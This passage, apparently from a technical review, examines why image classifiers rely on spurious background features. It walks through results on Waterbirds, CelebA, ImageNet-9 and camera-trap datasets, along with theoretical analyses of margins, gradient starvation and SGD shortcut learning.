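| Waterbirds, best model with no training errors | 0% | 42.4% |

The large models fitted every training image of a blond man or a water bird on land, but failed on new ones. The small models couldn't fit everything, but what they learned worked in all the groups. With ordinary training, model size made little difference to worst-group error, which was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size, while the best average errors were 4.6% and 4.2%.

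Groups in real datasets can differ in other ways, so these results alone don't show that the spurious feature caused the large models' errors. To test this, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy copies of the label and 100 less noisy copies of a spurious feature. The feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. Large models again did badly in the worst group, with about 55% error, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers replaced the spurious copies with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones.

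The harm from increasing model size depended on the majority group's share of the examples and on the signal-to-noise ratio of the spurious features relative to that of the core features. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. Larger models did worse on that group only when the spurious features were informative enough relative to the core features.

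Sagawa and colleagues explain both findings by the number of examples a model must memorise. In the artificial data, a rule that averages the 100 core copies is right about 84% of the time, which leaves roughly 480 of the 3,000 examples to memorise. A rule based on the spurious copies identifies the attribute almost perfectly, so it leaves only the 300 minority examples. With equal groups, it would leave 1,500. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, it should produce the spurious rule when the minority is small and the core rule when the groups are equal.

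#### The linear analysis

Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose input consists of one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise, and the spurious feature is the spurious attribute plus Gaussian noise. The noise features carry no information about the label or the spurious attribute. But when N is much larger than the number of examples, each example's noise vector is nearly at right angles to all the others. The classifier can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which changes that example's score and hardly affects any other.

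Memorising adds to the norm. If each noise list has squared length σ², raising one example's score by c adds about c²/σ² to the squared norm. With n training examples, of which n_min are in the minority groups, the two strategies compare as follows:

spurious feature plus memorised minority: squared norm ≤ constant + constant × n_min/σ²

core feature plus memorised errors: squared norm ≥ constant × n/σ²

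The core feature is noisy, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature only has to memorise the minority examples. When these are a small enough fraction of the training set, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm, and the maximum-margin classifier will resemble it.

The theorem uses this comparison to bound the worst-group error. It assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, at least 100 minority examples, a core feature with noise variance of at least 1, a nearly noiseless spurious feature, and limits on the size of the noise features. Under these conditions, for large enough N, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds with high probability. With 2,000 majority examples per minority example, a core noise variance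 of exactly 1, no noise features and unlimited data, an upweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter.

A ratio of 2,000 to 1 is far more extreme than in either image dataset. The theorem also doesn't cover a perfect core feature, since its core feature alone would mislabel at least 16% of examples. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a real core feature might be accurate but need a large norm because it is complex. Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew is close to that case. In both analyses, the classifier uses the spurious feature because handling a few exceptions takes less norm than classifying every example by the core feature.

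#### Why subsampling helped and upweighting didn't

Sagawa and colleagues also tried *subsampling*, randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Even with so little data, larger models now did better than smaller ones, both on average and in the worst group. On CelebA, a large subsampled model had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best upweighted model, which was the smallest, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

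Upweighting and subsampling both make the groups count equally in the loss, but only subsampling changes the maximum-margin classifier. That classifier must give every training example a margin of at least 1, whatever its weight. A model that can separate the data and trains for long enough will therefore approach the same solution with or without upweighting. Subsampling discards majority examples along with their margin requirements, so a classifier that relies on the core feature has fewer examples to memorise. In Nagarajan and colleagues' terms, upweighting removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew, while subsampling reduces both.

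If this explanation is right, upweighting should work when something prevents the model from fitting every example. Sagawa and colleagues found this with strong regularisation, which lowered the worst-group error of large upweighted models, although on CelebA the best upweighted model was still a small one. Bombari and Mondelli's proof that regularisation can create dependence on the background is for a model that minimises an unweighted average, so it need not conflict with this result. Without upweighting, Sagawa and colleagues' models also did badly in the worst group at every strength of regularisation.

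### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

So far the analysis has mostly concerned where training ends up. A spurious feature can also win because the network learns it first.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complex ones. Shah and colleagues applied the idea to spurious features in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this line of work typically assumes that the core and spurious features both predict the label perfectly, but that the spurious one is simpler, for instance because a straight line can separate its values. If every water bird in training is on water, a network might need only the average colour of the image to label it. Recognising a bird's outline takes several layers of processing, so gradient descent finds the colour rule sooner.

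Learning the background first can be harmful because the network may then not learn the bird as well. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) studied one reason for this, called *gradient starvation*. With the cross-entropy loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right class. Once the model classifies an example correctly and confidently, even if it relies only on the background, that example has little further influence.

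Suppose the background is right in 95% of images, and the network has learned to give a 95% probability to whichever class the background indicates. At the start of training, each example had an influence of 0.5. Now the majority examples have an influence of 0.05 and the minority examples 0.95. The average push towards learning the bird's shape has fallen from 0.5 to

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

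Half of what remains comes from the 5% of images in the minority groups. Without those groups, the push would be 0.05 and would keep falling as the network became more confident.

This calculation assumes the network can learn shape as directly as it learns the background. If the shape is more complex, the network may learn little of it before the gradient shrinks.

### A shortcut competing with XOR

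*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small neural network can use a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases, which form the minority groups. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random.

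The third number correlates directly with the label, so a weight on it is useful immediately. Neither of the first two numbers correlates with the label on its own. They are informative only in combination, and no linear rule can capture that combination.

The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The second layer gives each neuron's output a positive or negative weight. Four neurons are enough to compute XOR exactly, so the network can represent the right rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse training by *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Every batch is new, so no example is used twice and memorising examples doesn't help.

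In the first of several training phases, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as its second-layer weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the spurious weight grows exponentially. The XOR component also grows in proportion to its own size, but the constant part of its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, so it falls far behind. The network's output soon depends almost entirely on the spurious feature.

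The last phase takes up most of training. The network is now confident on the majority examples, so their influence shrinks and the spurious weight grows more slowly. But this also suppresses the XOR component, by a factor that falls exponentially as the average margin rises. The effect resembles gradient starvation, but LaBonte and Muthukumar derive it for a nonlinear network with both layers training at once.

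The theorem states that, with high probability, accuracy approaches 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups as d grows, after training on a number of examples that, up to smaller factors, would be enough to learn XOR without the spurious feature. The main restriction is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log d, so the minority groups' share of the data approaches zero as the inputs get longer. The proof also requires small initial weights and batches of many more than d examples.

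The restriction on λ is needed only for the last phase, and relaxing it appears to change the outcome. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with d = 100 and fixed values of λ. When λ was large enough, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The network ended up with separate sets of neurons for the two features. It never fully unlearned the spurious feature, but it could classify both majority and minority examples correctly.

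They also give a simplified calculation for a single neuron. The spurious feature's contribution to the margin stops growing at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is once again the log-odds of the spurious feature. The XOR component then grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

By this formula, an XOR component that starts at 0.01 overtakes the spurious one after about 13 units of time when λ is 10%, 59 units when λ is 1%, and 400 units when λ is 0.1%. (One unit is a number of training steps equal to one divided by the learning rate.) These figures are only a rough guide because the calculation leaves out interactions between neurons. Reliance on the shortcut may therefore be temporary whenever the minority groups keep a fixed share of the data, but it could last longer than any practical training run if that share is tiny.

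### A case for small batches

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) are more favourable to SGD. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, they claim that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while the randomness of SGD's small batches favours the core feature.

They assume that the network already contains one subnetwork for the core feature and another for the shortcut. Each training example is a player in a game. Its strategy is whichever subnetwork its gradient mainly improves, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more examples, and examples occasionally switch at random.

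The payoffs depend on how far training of each subnetwork has progressed. With one invented choice of values in Li and colleagues' formula, where the shortcut subnetwork has a head start, they are:

| | Update improves core subnetwork | Update improves shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Example uses core strategy | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Example uses shortcut strategy | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An example does best by matching the others. Examples earn 1.2 if they all use the core strategy and 0.6 if they all use the shortcut, but an example that adopts the core strategy alone loses 0.6. If every update uses the whole dataset, the core strategy earns more only when over 57% of all examples already use it. Random switches rarely produce such a large majority, and Li and colleagues prove that in the long run, as switches become rare, all the examples use the shortcut strategy.

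With small batches, the core strategy can have the higher payoff even when nearly all examples in the dataset use the shortcut. A few examples that use the core strategy may happen to fall into the same batch, and with the payoffs above, they do better than the rest if they make up more than about two-thirds of it. The number of switches this takes depends on the size of the batch, not the dataset. Li and colleagues prove that, in a large enough dataset, all examples eventually use the core strategy, provided that its payoff stays above the shortcut's when each strategy is matched with its own kind of update.

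This theorem is about the game, which is only an approximate model of training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their random batches don't correspond exactly to real ones. They also note that the core strategy's advantage shrinks as the network memorises noise, and that a large early lead for the shortcut is hard to reverse. A further model, which tracks both subnetworks through training, gives the weaker result that, under certain conditions, more randomness in the optimisation doesn't increase the final bias towards the shortcut.

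Their experiment used coloured digits in which the colour was right 90% of the time. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but the examples' gradients separated by colour in the full-batch network and by digit in the small-batch one. On new data with the same make-up, accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. Even if every error was on a miscoloured digit, the error rates on those digits would be at most 29% and 19%, so both networks had learned a good deal about the digits. Small batches also mean more steps in each pass through the data, and more steps by themselves reduce the reliance on colour that comes from statistical skew. Attributing the difference to the randomness of small batches would require runs with equal numbers of steps.

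### Whether the two results conflict

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network trained by SGD in batches uses the shortcut, but Li and colleagues argue that training in batches favours the core feature. Their assumptions differ enough that both can be true.

| | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they analyse | SGD on a two-layer network | A game that approximates training |
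| Core feature at the start | Barely present in random weights | Already has its own subnetwork |
| Batches | Large, so steps are close to the average | Small enough for chance groupings to matter |
| Minority groups | Vanishingly rare | Share doesn't appear in the payoffs |
| Length of training | About as long as XOR alone would need | Unlimited |

The most important difference is probably at the start of training. In the XOR problem, the shortcut prevents the network from developing a sizable core component in the time available. Li and colleagues start with a core subnetwork that only needs more training, so their theorem can't show that small batches would help a network find XOR in the first place. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof also uses large batches, which average out most of the randomness that Li and colleagues credit with the improvement. In this respect, the proof is closer to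 Li and colleagues' full-batch case.

The findings are similar where the settings are closest. Li and colleagues' coloured digits have a minority share of 10%, and their networks learn the colour quickly and the digit later. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show the same order when the minority share is large enough. Those simulations used batches of 5,000 examples with only 100 numbers each, so the training steps had fairly little randomness, yet the XOR component still overtook the shortcut. Having enough minority examples may therefore explain the late recovery in both cases. Training on the XOR problem with the same minority share and number of steps, but much smaller batches, would show whether randomness also helps.

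## Experiments that alter the background

Researchers can test whether a particular network relies on the background by keeping the bird the same and changing the scene behind it. If the network's output then changes, the cause must be the new background or the editing.

### How Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues combined birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which gives each bird's species and exact outline, with scenes from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. They counted seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as water birds, and all other species as land birds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto an ocean or lake for a water background, or onto a bamboo or broadleaf forest for a land background.

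In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background and 5% on the other. From the totals given earlier, the groups must have roughly these sizes:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Land birds | about 180 | about 3,490 |

Land birds outnumber water birds by more than three to one, so a water bird on land is in the rarer class as well as a rare combination. A model that guesses the more common class when unsure would also do badly on these birds.

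In the test set, however, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few minority images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculated the average of 97.3% by weighting the accuracy on each of the four groups by that group's share of the training data.

Their main results give this average and the lowest of the four accuracies, which together limit what the others can be. An average of 97.3% is too high for the group at 60.0% to be one of the two large ones, so it must be a minority group. The model must also have been right on at least 90% or so of the same type of bird on its usual background. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for two other runs with ordinary training:

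| Training run | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Same type of bird, usual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | at least 90% |
| Much stronger penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | at least 85% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | at least 77% |

A wider search over the training settings raised worst-group accuracy only to 63.7%.

The birds on the two backgrounds come from the same collection, so a model that ignored the background should do about equally well on both. The difference of 30 points or more means the background affected the output. Water birds on land are rare, which can explain why the model never learned to ignore the forest, but their rarity would not affect a model that used only the bird. The accuracy of 6.7% after a single pass is far worse than guessing, as we would expect if the network learns the background first.

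One other possible explanation for these figures is that leaves and branches make any bird harder to detect. A model that can't detect the bird may default to "land bird", the more common label. It would then fail on water birds in forests without having learned to associate forests with land birds.

### Artificial features and faults

Each Waterbirds image combines a real bird with a real scene from a different photograph. The pasted bird has no reflection or shadow in the scene, and its size may not suit it. There are only four kinds of scene. The researchers chose the 5% share of mismatches and used it for all water birds, although in nature a mallard spends much more time on land than an albatross does, and neither is likely to be found in a bamboo forest. Sagawa and colleagues also started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,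 so it may already have relied on backgrounds to some extent before it was trained on Waterbirds.

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for reducing reliance on spurious features, reports two faults in the dataset. Some scenes from Places already contained birds, so a picture labelled "land bird" might also show a water bird. Some land birds were also labelled "water bird" because some species have similar names.

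The wrong labels particularly affect the worst group. A land bird in a forest that is mislabelled as a water bird falls into the group of water birds on land. Both the bird and the background suggest "land bird", but that correct answer counts as an error.

After removing the pictures with extra birds and correcting the labels, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% with ordinary training. They compare this with the published 60%, not with a run of their own on the uncorrected data. Their average accuracy was 94.0%, below the published 97.3%, so the two runs probably differed in other ways too, and it is unclear how much of the 21-point gain comes from the corrections. The worst group was still 13 points below the average.

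Waterbirds remains a standard benchmark. For example, *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test another method for improving worst-group accuracy. Worst-group figures from different papers may not be comparable if the papers used different versions of the dataset.

### ImageNet-9

Researchers created the correlation in Waterbirds, but Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied correlations that were already present in ImageNet. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They also made a training set about four times as large from all the ImageNet photographs in these classes.

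They located the object in each photograph with the rectangular box that ImageNet supplies, or with GrabCut, an algorithm that cuts out an object along its outline. They then removed the object, removed the background, or pasted the object onto the background of another photograph.

The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks. The first two were trained on unedited photographs, and the third on pictures in which every object had a background from a randomly chosen class. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

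| Test images | Unedited training set | Larger unedited set | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from one fixed other class | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
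| Object replaced by a black silhouette | 42.2% | 55.8% | 26.7% |
| Object's box blacked out | 32.9% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
| Object's box filled with pieces of background | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

Pasting can leave rough edges and traces of the original background, which might confuse a model whatever the new background is. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of pasted picture. Their *background gap* is the accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class minus the accuracy with backgrounds from a random class. It is 20.2 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. The true effect may be slightly larger, since about one random background in nine should come from the object's own class by chance.

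For the third network, the gap is almost zero. A mismatched background therefore doesn't make the pasted objects harder to recognise for a network trained on images whose backgrounds don't help predict the label. But this network also scored 12.8 points lower than the first on unedited photographs. The experiment doesn't show how much of that difference came from lacking a useful background cue and how much came from never having seen an unedited photograph in training.

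The last two rows of the table show that the background alone is informative. Networks trained only on pictures without objects were right on 42% to 49% of the unedited photographs. Not all of this accuracy comes from the background, because the size of a blacked-out box indicates the size of the object. Xiao and colleagues checked this with a network trained only on objects against black, so it had no backgrounds to learn from. It was still right on about 23% of the pictures without objects.

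#### How many photographs need their background

Xiao and colleagues also examined the test set image by image and estimate that the first network needed the background for about 35% of the images, meaning it was right on the unedited image but wrong once the object had a random background.

This estimate is probably too high. The network's accuracy is 32.4 points lower on random backgrounds than on the unedited photographs, but it already falls by 12.2 points when the new background comes from the right class. Some of that smaller loss must come from the editing, or from backgrounds that suit the class but not the particular object, such as a goldfish bowl behind a shark.

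#### The worst background for each object

Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the model predict the background's class. The model classified 52% of the non-insect objects as insects on the most effective insect background, and 66.55% on at least one insect background. Most insect backgrounds caused this error much less often.

An object counts as vulnerable if any single background in a large pool changes the model's answer, so the 87.5% is not an error rate and would tend to grow with the size of the pool. With one random background per object, the network with the larger training set was still right 75.6% of the time. The search is more relevant when someone can choose the background to deceive the model, or when an object will eventually appear in front of many backgrounds.

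### Whether more accurate models depend less on backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues compared five networks trained on all of ImageNet with five trained only on the larger nine-class set. They conclude that more accurate models make better use of backgrounds and are more robust to misleading ones. The table shows the least and most accurate network of each kind. Its last column, which is not in their paper, is the error rate on random backgrounds divided by the error rate on backgrounds from the right class.

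| Network | Right-class background | Random background | Background gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes, least accurate | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 points | 1.9 |
| Nine classes, most accurate | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 points | 2.4 |
| All of ImageNet, least accurate | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 1.4 |
| All of ImageNet, most accurate | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 points | 1.5 |

The more accurate networks have a smaller gap, so they lose fewer correct answers when the background is random. But they also make fewer errors to begin with. Their ratio of errors is no lower, and in the nine-class comparison it is clearly higher. So whether they rely less on backgrounds depends partly on the measure used. The gap also doesn't always shrink as accuracy rises, since the smallest among the five ImageNet networks, 6.0 points, belongs to the third most accurate. All ten networks are designs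 from 2020 or earlier and were trained only on ImageNet photographs, so these figures don't show how current systems behave.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps than those trained on nine classes, and Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that ImageNet's narrower classes force a network to rely on the object, because two breeds of dog often appear in the same surroundings. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. The second explanation was the amount of data. When they varied the size of the training set, overall accuracy rose with more data but the gap hardly changed, which agrees with the earlier calculation for more data of the same kind. Their other results are less clear, since the gap was 20.2 points with the original training set and 14.3 with the larger one. Xiao and colleagues do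 not explain why the ImageNet networks had smaller gaps.

### Changing the strength of the cue in steps

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) and its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

To study predictivity, they drew sets of 1,200 training images from a version of Waterbirds. The bird matched the label in 99% of images in every set, while the background's predictivity rose in steps from one set to the next. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on each set and tested each trained model on 1,000 images in which the bird and background corresponded to the same label and 1,000 in which they corresponded to opposite labels.

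As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where the cues agreed and fell sharply on images where they conflicted. Hermann and colleagues also plotted these accuracies for an ideal classifier that knows how predictive each cue is, and they changed much less. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no cues, the ideal classifier's accuracies wouldn't change at all until the background was right more than 99% of the time, because until then the best rule is to classify by the bird.

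This experiment rules out an explanation that the evidence from Waterbirds left open. Branches and leaves hide a bird equally well in every version of the test, so they can't explain why the model does worse on conflicting images when the correlation in its training data is stronger.

Hermann and colleagues infer that the background must be more available to the network than the bird, because predictivity alone would not justify so much reliance on it. But the ideal classifier is given the type of bird in each picture, while the network has to learn to recognise water birds from 1,200 photographs. If the network often gets the bird wrong, the background may be its better cue, as in the earlier worked example. High availability may therefore mean only that the background is less noisy than the bird once a network has processed the image.

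#### Making the background harder to use

They next changed the availability of the background while keeping the bird's predictivity at 99%. In some training sets they removed one to eight of the squares around the bird in a three-by-three grid. In others they turned the background grey, blurred it, added noise to it, or enlarged the bird. They trained at least 500 models for each type of change.

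When the background was harder to use, the models were generally more accurate on images where bird and background conflicted. Changing the background's availability also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, in which only a new last layer was trained, though it did better overall. Enlarging the bird is the least informative change because it makes the bird easier to see and also hides the background. Removing squares of the background leaves the bird unchanged, so any improvement must come from the loss of background.

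Classifiers may favour the background simply because of its size. A lake or a forest usually fills much more of a photograph than a bird does. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size with artificial images of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape indicated the label. When both colours predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. With a circle four times the size of the square, the network relied on the circle more than an ideal classifier would, even when the circle's colour was the less reliable cue.

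They also derived a formula for how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let a be the factor by which the input amplifies a feature, and let μ be the feature's average value for the positive class, in standard deviations, so that its predictivity is Φ(μ). The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

A bird that predicts the label correctly 99% of the time has μ = 2.33, and a background that does so 95% of the time has μ = 1.64. The network is more sensitive to the background once the input amplifies it 1.42 times as much as the bird. Linear networks have no such bias toward the amplified feature. The derivation rests on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result indicates which feature the network is more sensitive to, but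 not how much more.

### From edited pictures to unedited ones

In all these experiments, changing the background changed the model's answers. How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly backgrounds correlate with labels in ordinary training data and how often misleading backgrounds appear after training. In Waterbirds, the researchers chose both the correlation and the frequency. Hermann and colleagues' curves imply that different choices would have changed the worst-group accuracy, so the 60.0% can't be used to estimate accuracy on bird photographs in general.

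ImageNet-9 gives a better idea of the first quantity, because two of the networks in the table were trained on images with unedited backgrounds. It also allows a rough estimate of the second. Xiao and colleagues counted the unedited test photographs that met three conditions: the first network misclassified the photograph, gave the same wrong answer when given only the background, and classified the object correctly on a random background. These photographs made up about 3% of the test set, or roughly a fifth of the network's errors.

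This low figure applies to test photographs from the same source as the training photographs, where most animals are in their usual surroundings. Xiao and colleagues also left out pictures with more than one marked object and removed some others by hand. Misleading backgrounds could be much more common in animal photographs from regions that ImageNet's photographers seldom visited.

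## Wildlife photographs: camera traps and animals in unusual places

The two best-known examples of a model relying on the background involve a cow on a beach and a husky in the snow. Neither example shows how often such errors happen.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes a figure showing how ClarifAI.com, a commercial service that tags photographs, labelled three pictures of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the five labels with the highest confidence included "cow", at 0.99. For one picture of cows by the sea, the top five included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another, they included "mammal" but not "cow". "Cow" could have been the sixth label for either seaside picture, and the cows in the three photographs may differ in size or pose as well as surroundings. The figure illustrates the problem, but the paper's evidence comes from a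 separate study with fixed cameras.

The husky example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which presents a method for explaining a model's outputs. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, which left both minority groups empty. The classifier's only input was the output of an early layer of an image network, and such layers mostly respond to edges and colours. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers write that they trained this bad classifier intentionally, to find out whether people would notice.

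Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. Some may have become suspicious because they had to answer the same questions twice. The experiment suggests that explanations help people spot a shortcut, but it can't show that a network would learn the snow rule from photographs that weren't selected to teach it.

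### Twenty fixed cameras

A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when it detects heat or movement. This suited Beery and colleagues because the scenery at each location hardly changes and no photographer chooses what to include. They randomly selected 20 locations in the American Southwest, a region small enough that much the same animals and plants appear throughout. The cameras had taken 57,868 images, some of which show no animal. The labels cover 15 classes of animal, some single species such as the coyote and others broader groups such as birds.

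Beery and colleagues took an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 13,553 images taken on even days at ten of the locations. They tested it on 15,827 images taken on odd days at the same locations and on 23,275 images from nine other locations. They used the remaining location to decide when to stop training.

They trained one version on whole images and another on images cropped to the box that human annotators had drawn around the animal. Because a camera trap can take up to five frames in a row, they also scored whole sequences, counting a sequence as correct either if the most confident answer was correct or, more generously, if the answer on any frame was correct. The table gives the error rates excluding empty images. Its last two columns compare the new locations with the seen ones.

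| | Seen locations | New locations | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, single frames | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 2.2 |
| Whole images, most confident frame | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.8 points | 2.0 |
| Whole images, any frame right | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.8 points | 1.9 |
| Crops, single frames | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 2.4 |
| Crops, most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 points | 2.2 |
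| Crops, any frame right | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 points | 2.2 |

The error rates at the seen locations are probably lower than a user would get in practice. Nearly every test picture there comes from the day before or after a training day, so the vegetation and animals are much the same. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date made the task harder as the seasons changed. A classifier would presumably make more errors on pictures taken by the same cameras over the following year, which would make the gap between seen and new locations smaller.

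Adding more pictures from the same ten locations barely improved accuracy at new locations. In additional experiments with cropped images, accuracy there was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimate that training on 10,000 examples of a class gives the same error at new locations as training on 500 gives at locations already seen. The estimate is rough because it comes from trend lines that explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although the researchers expect that far more than ten would narrow the gap between seen and new locations.

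### What cropping removes

Cropping cut the error at new locations from 41.04% to 19.56%, a reduction of 52%. Much of this improvement must come from something other than the removal of misleading scenery, because cropping reduced the error slightly more, by 57%, at the seen locations, where the scenery is the same as in training. For instance, the network no longer has to find a small animal in a large picture, and the animal fills more of the input.

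The classifier for crops still has more than twice the error at new locations, so scenery outside the box cannot explain the whole gap. How much it could explain depends on the measure. Cropping removes about half of the gap in percentage points, but the ratio of errors is slightly higher with crops than with whole images.

However, the crops include some background. A rectangle around a coyote contains the ground between its legs and the brush behind it, in the same light and through the same lens as the rest of the picture. A network could still learn to associate these traces of a location with the animals that live there.

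### Other differences between the locations

Beery and colleagues found that the overall distribution of classes was similar in the two test sets, so the gap probably isn't due to the new locations having more difficult animals.

But the mix of species at each camera could also matter. Beery and colleagues note that each camera has its own distribution of animals, so location is a confounder, like the hospital in the earlier X-ray example. Suppose 80% of the pictures from one camera show rabbits and 20% show coyotes, while a second camera has the same number of pictures in the opposite proportions. A rule that recognises the camera from its scenery and names the usual animal is right 80% of the time. At a third camera the rule is useless, even if rabbits and coyotes are equally common overall in both the training and the test data. Comparing the overall distributions therefore can't rule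 out this problem. Training on data in which each animal is equally common at every camera would be a better test.

Some cameras use infrared light at night and others use a white flash, and cropping doesn't remove the resulting difference in appearance. Beery and colleagues count lighting as part of the environment and don't report results separately by camera type, so their figures don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar landscape from that of an unfamiliar kind of picture.

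The study contains some evidence against another possible explanation, that the animals at the new locations happened to be darker, more blurred or further away. Beery and colleagues also trained networks to draw boxes around the animals. One of these detectors had an average precision (100% is perfect) of 77.1% at seen locations and 70.2% at new ones. When they took the most confident box from each sequence, the scores were 84.8% and 84.1%. If the animals at the new locations had been much harder to see, the detector should have done considerably worse there.

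Finding an animal takes less detail than identifying its species, though. In one sequence of crops from a new location, the classifier labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82. In another, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon". A person might make either mistake, and neither obviously involves the background.

Beery and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises a network if its features reveal the location, and found no improvement. If the method had removed the location cues, this result would be evidence against them as the main cause, but the paper mentions the method only briefly and doesn't show that it removed them.

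### Later systems at new locations

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, includes a camera-trap dataset called iWildCam. Like Beery and colleagues' study, it tests models on cameras that supplied no training images. A new camera changes the scenery, light, viewpoint and mix of species at once, so any or all of these changes could explain a drop in score in either study.

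Many newer wildlife systems build on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images paired with their captions. CLIP turns both images and text into embeddings. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a coyote" and chooses the closest. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples for the task. Developers can also *fine-tune* a CLIP model, or train it further, on labelled examples.

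*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) used iWildCam to test whether learning from millions of different scenes makes a model less sensitive to a new camera. Using models first trained on ImageNet, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a model's performance at new cameras from its performance at familiar ones. The same line predicted the results of fine-tuned CLIP models, some of which had learned from 400 million examples. A CLIP model may still do better at new cameras, but only by about as much as its better performance at familiar ones would suggest. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found that CLIP's training data improved performance on Beery and colleagues' 20-camera dataset but had mixed effects on the other datasets.

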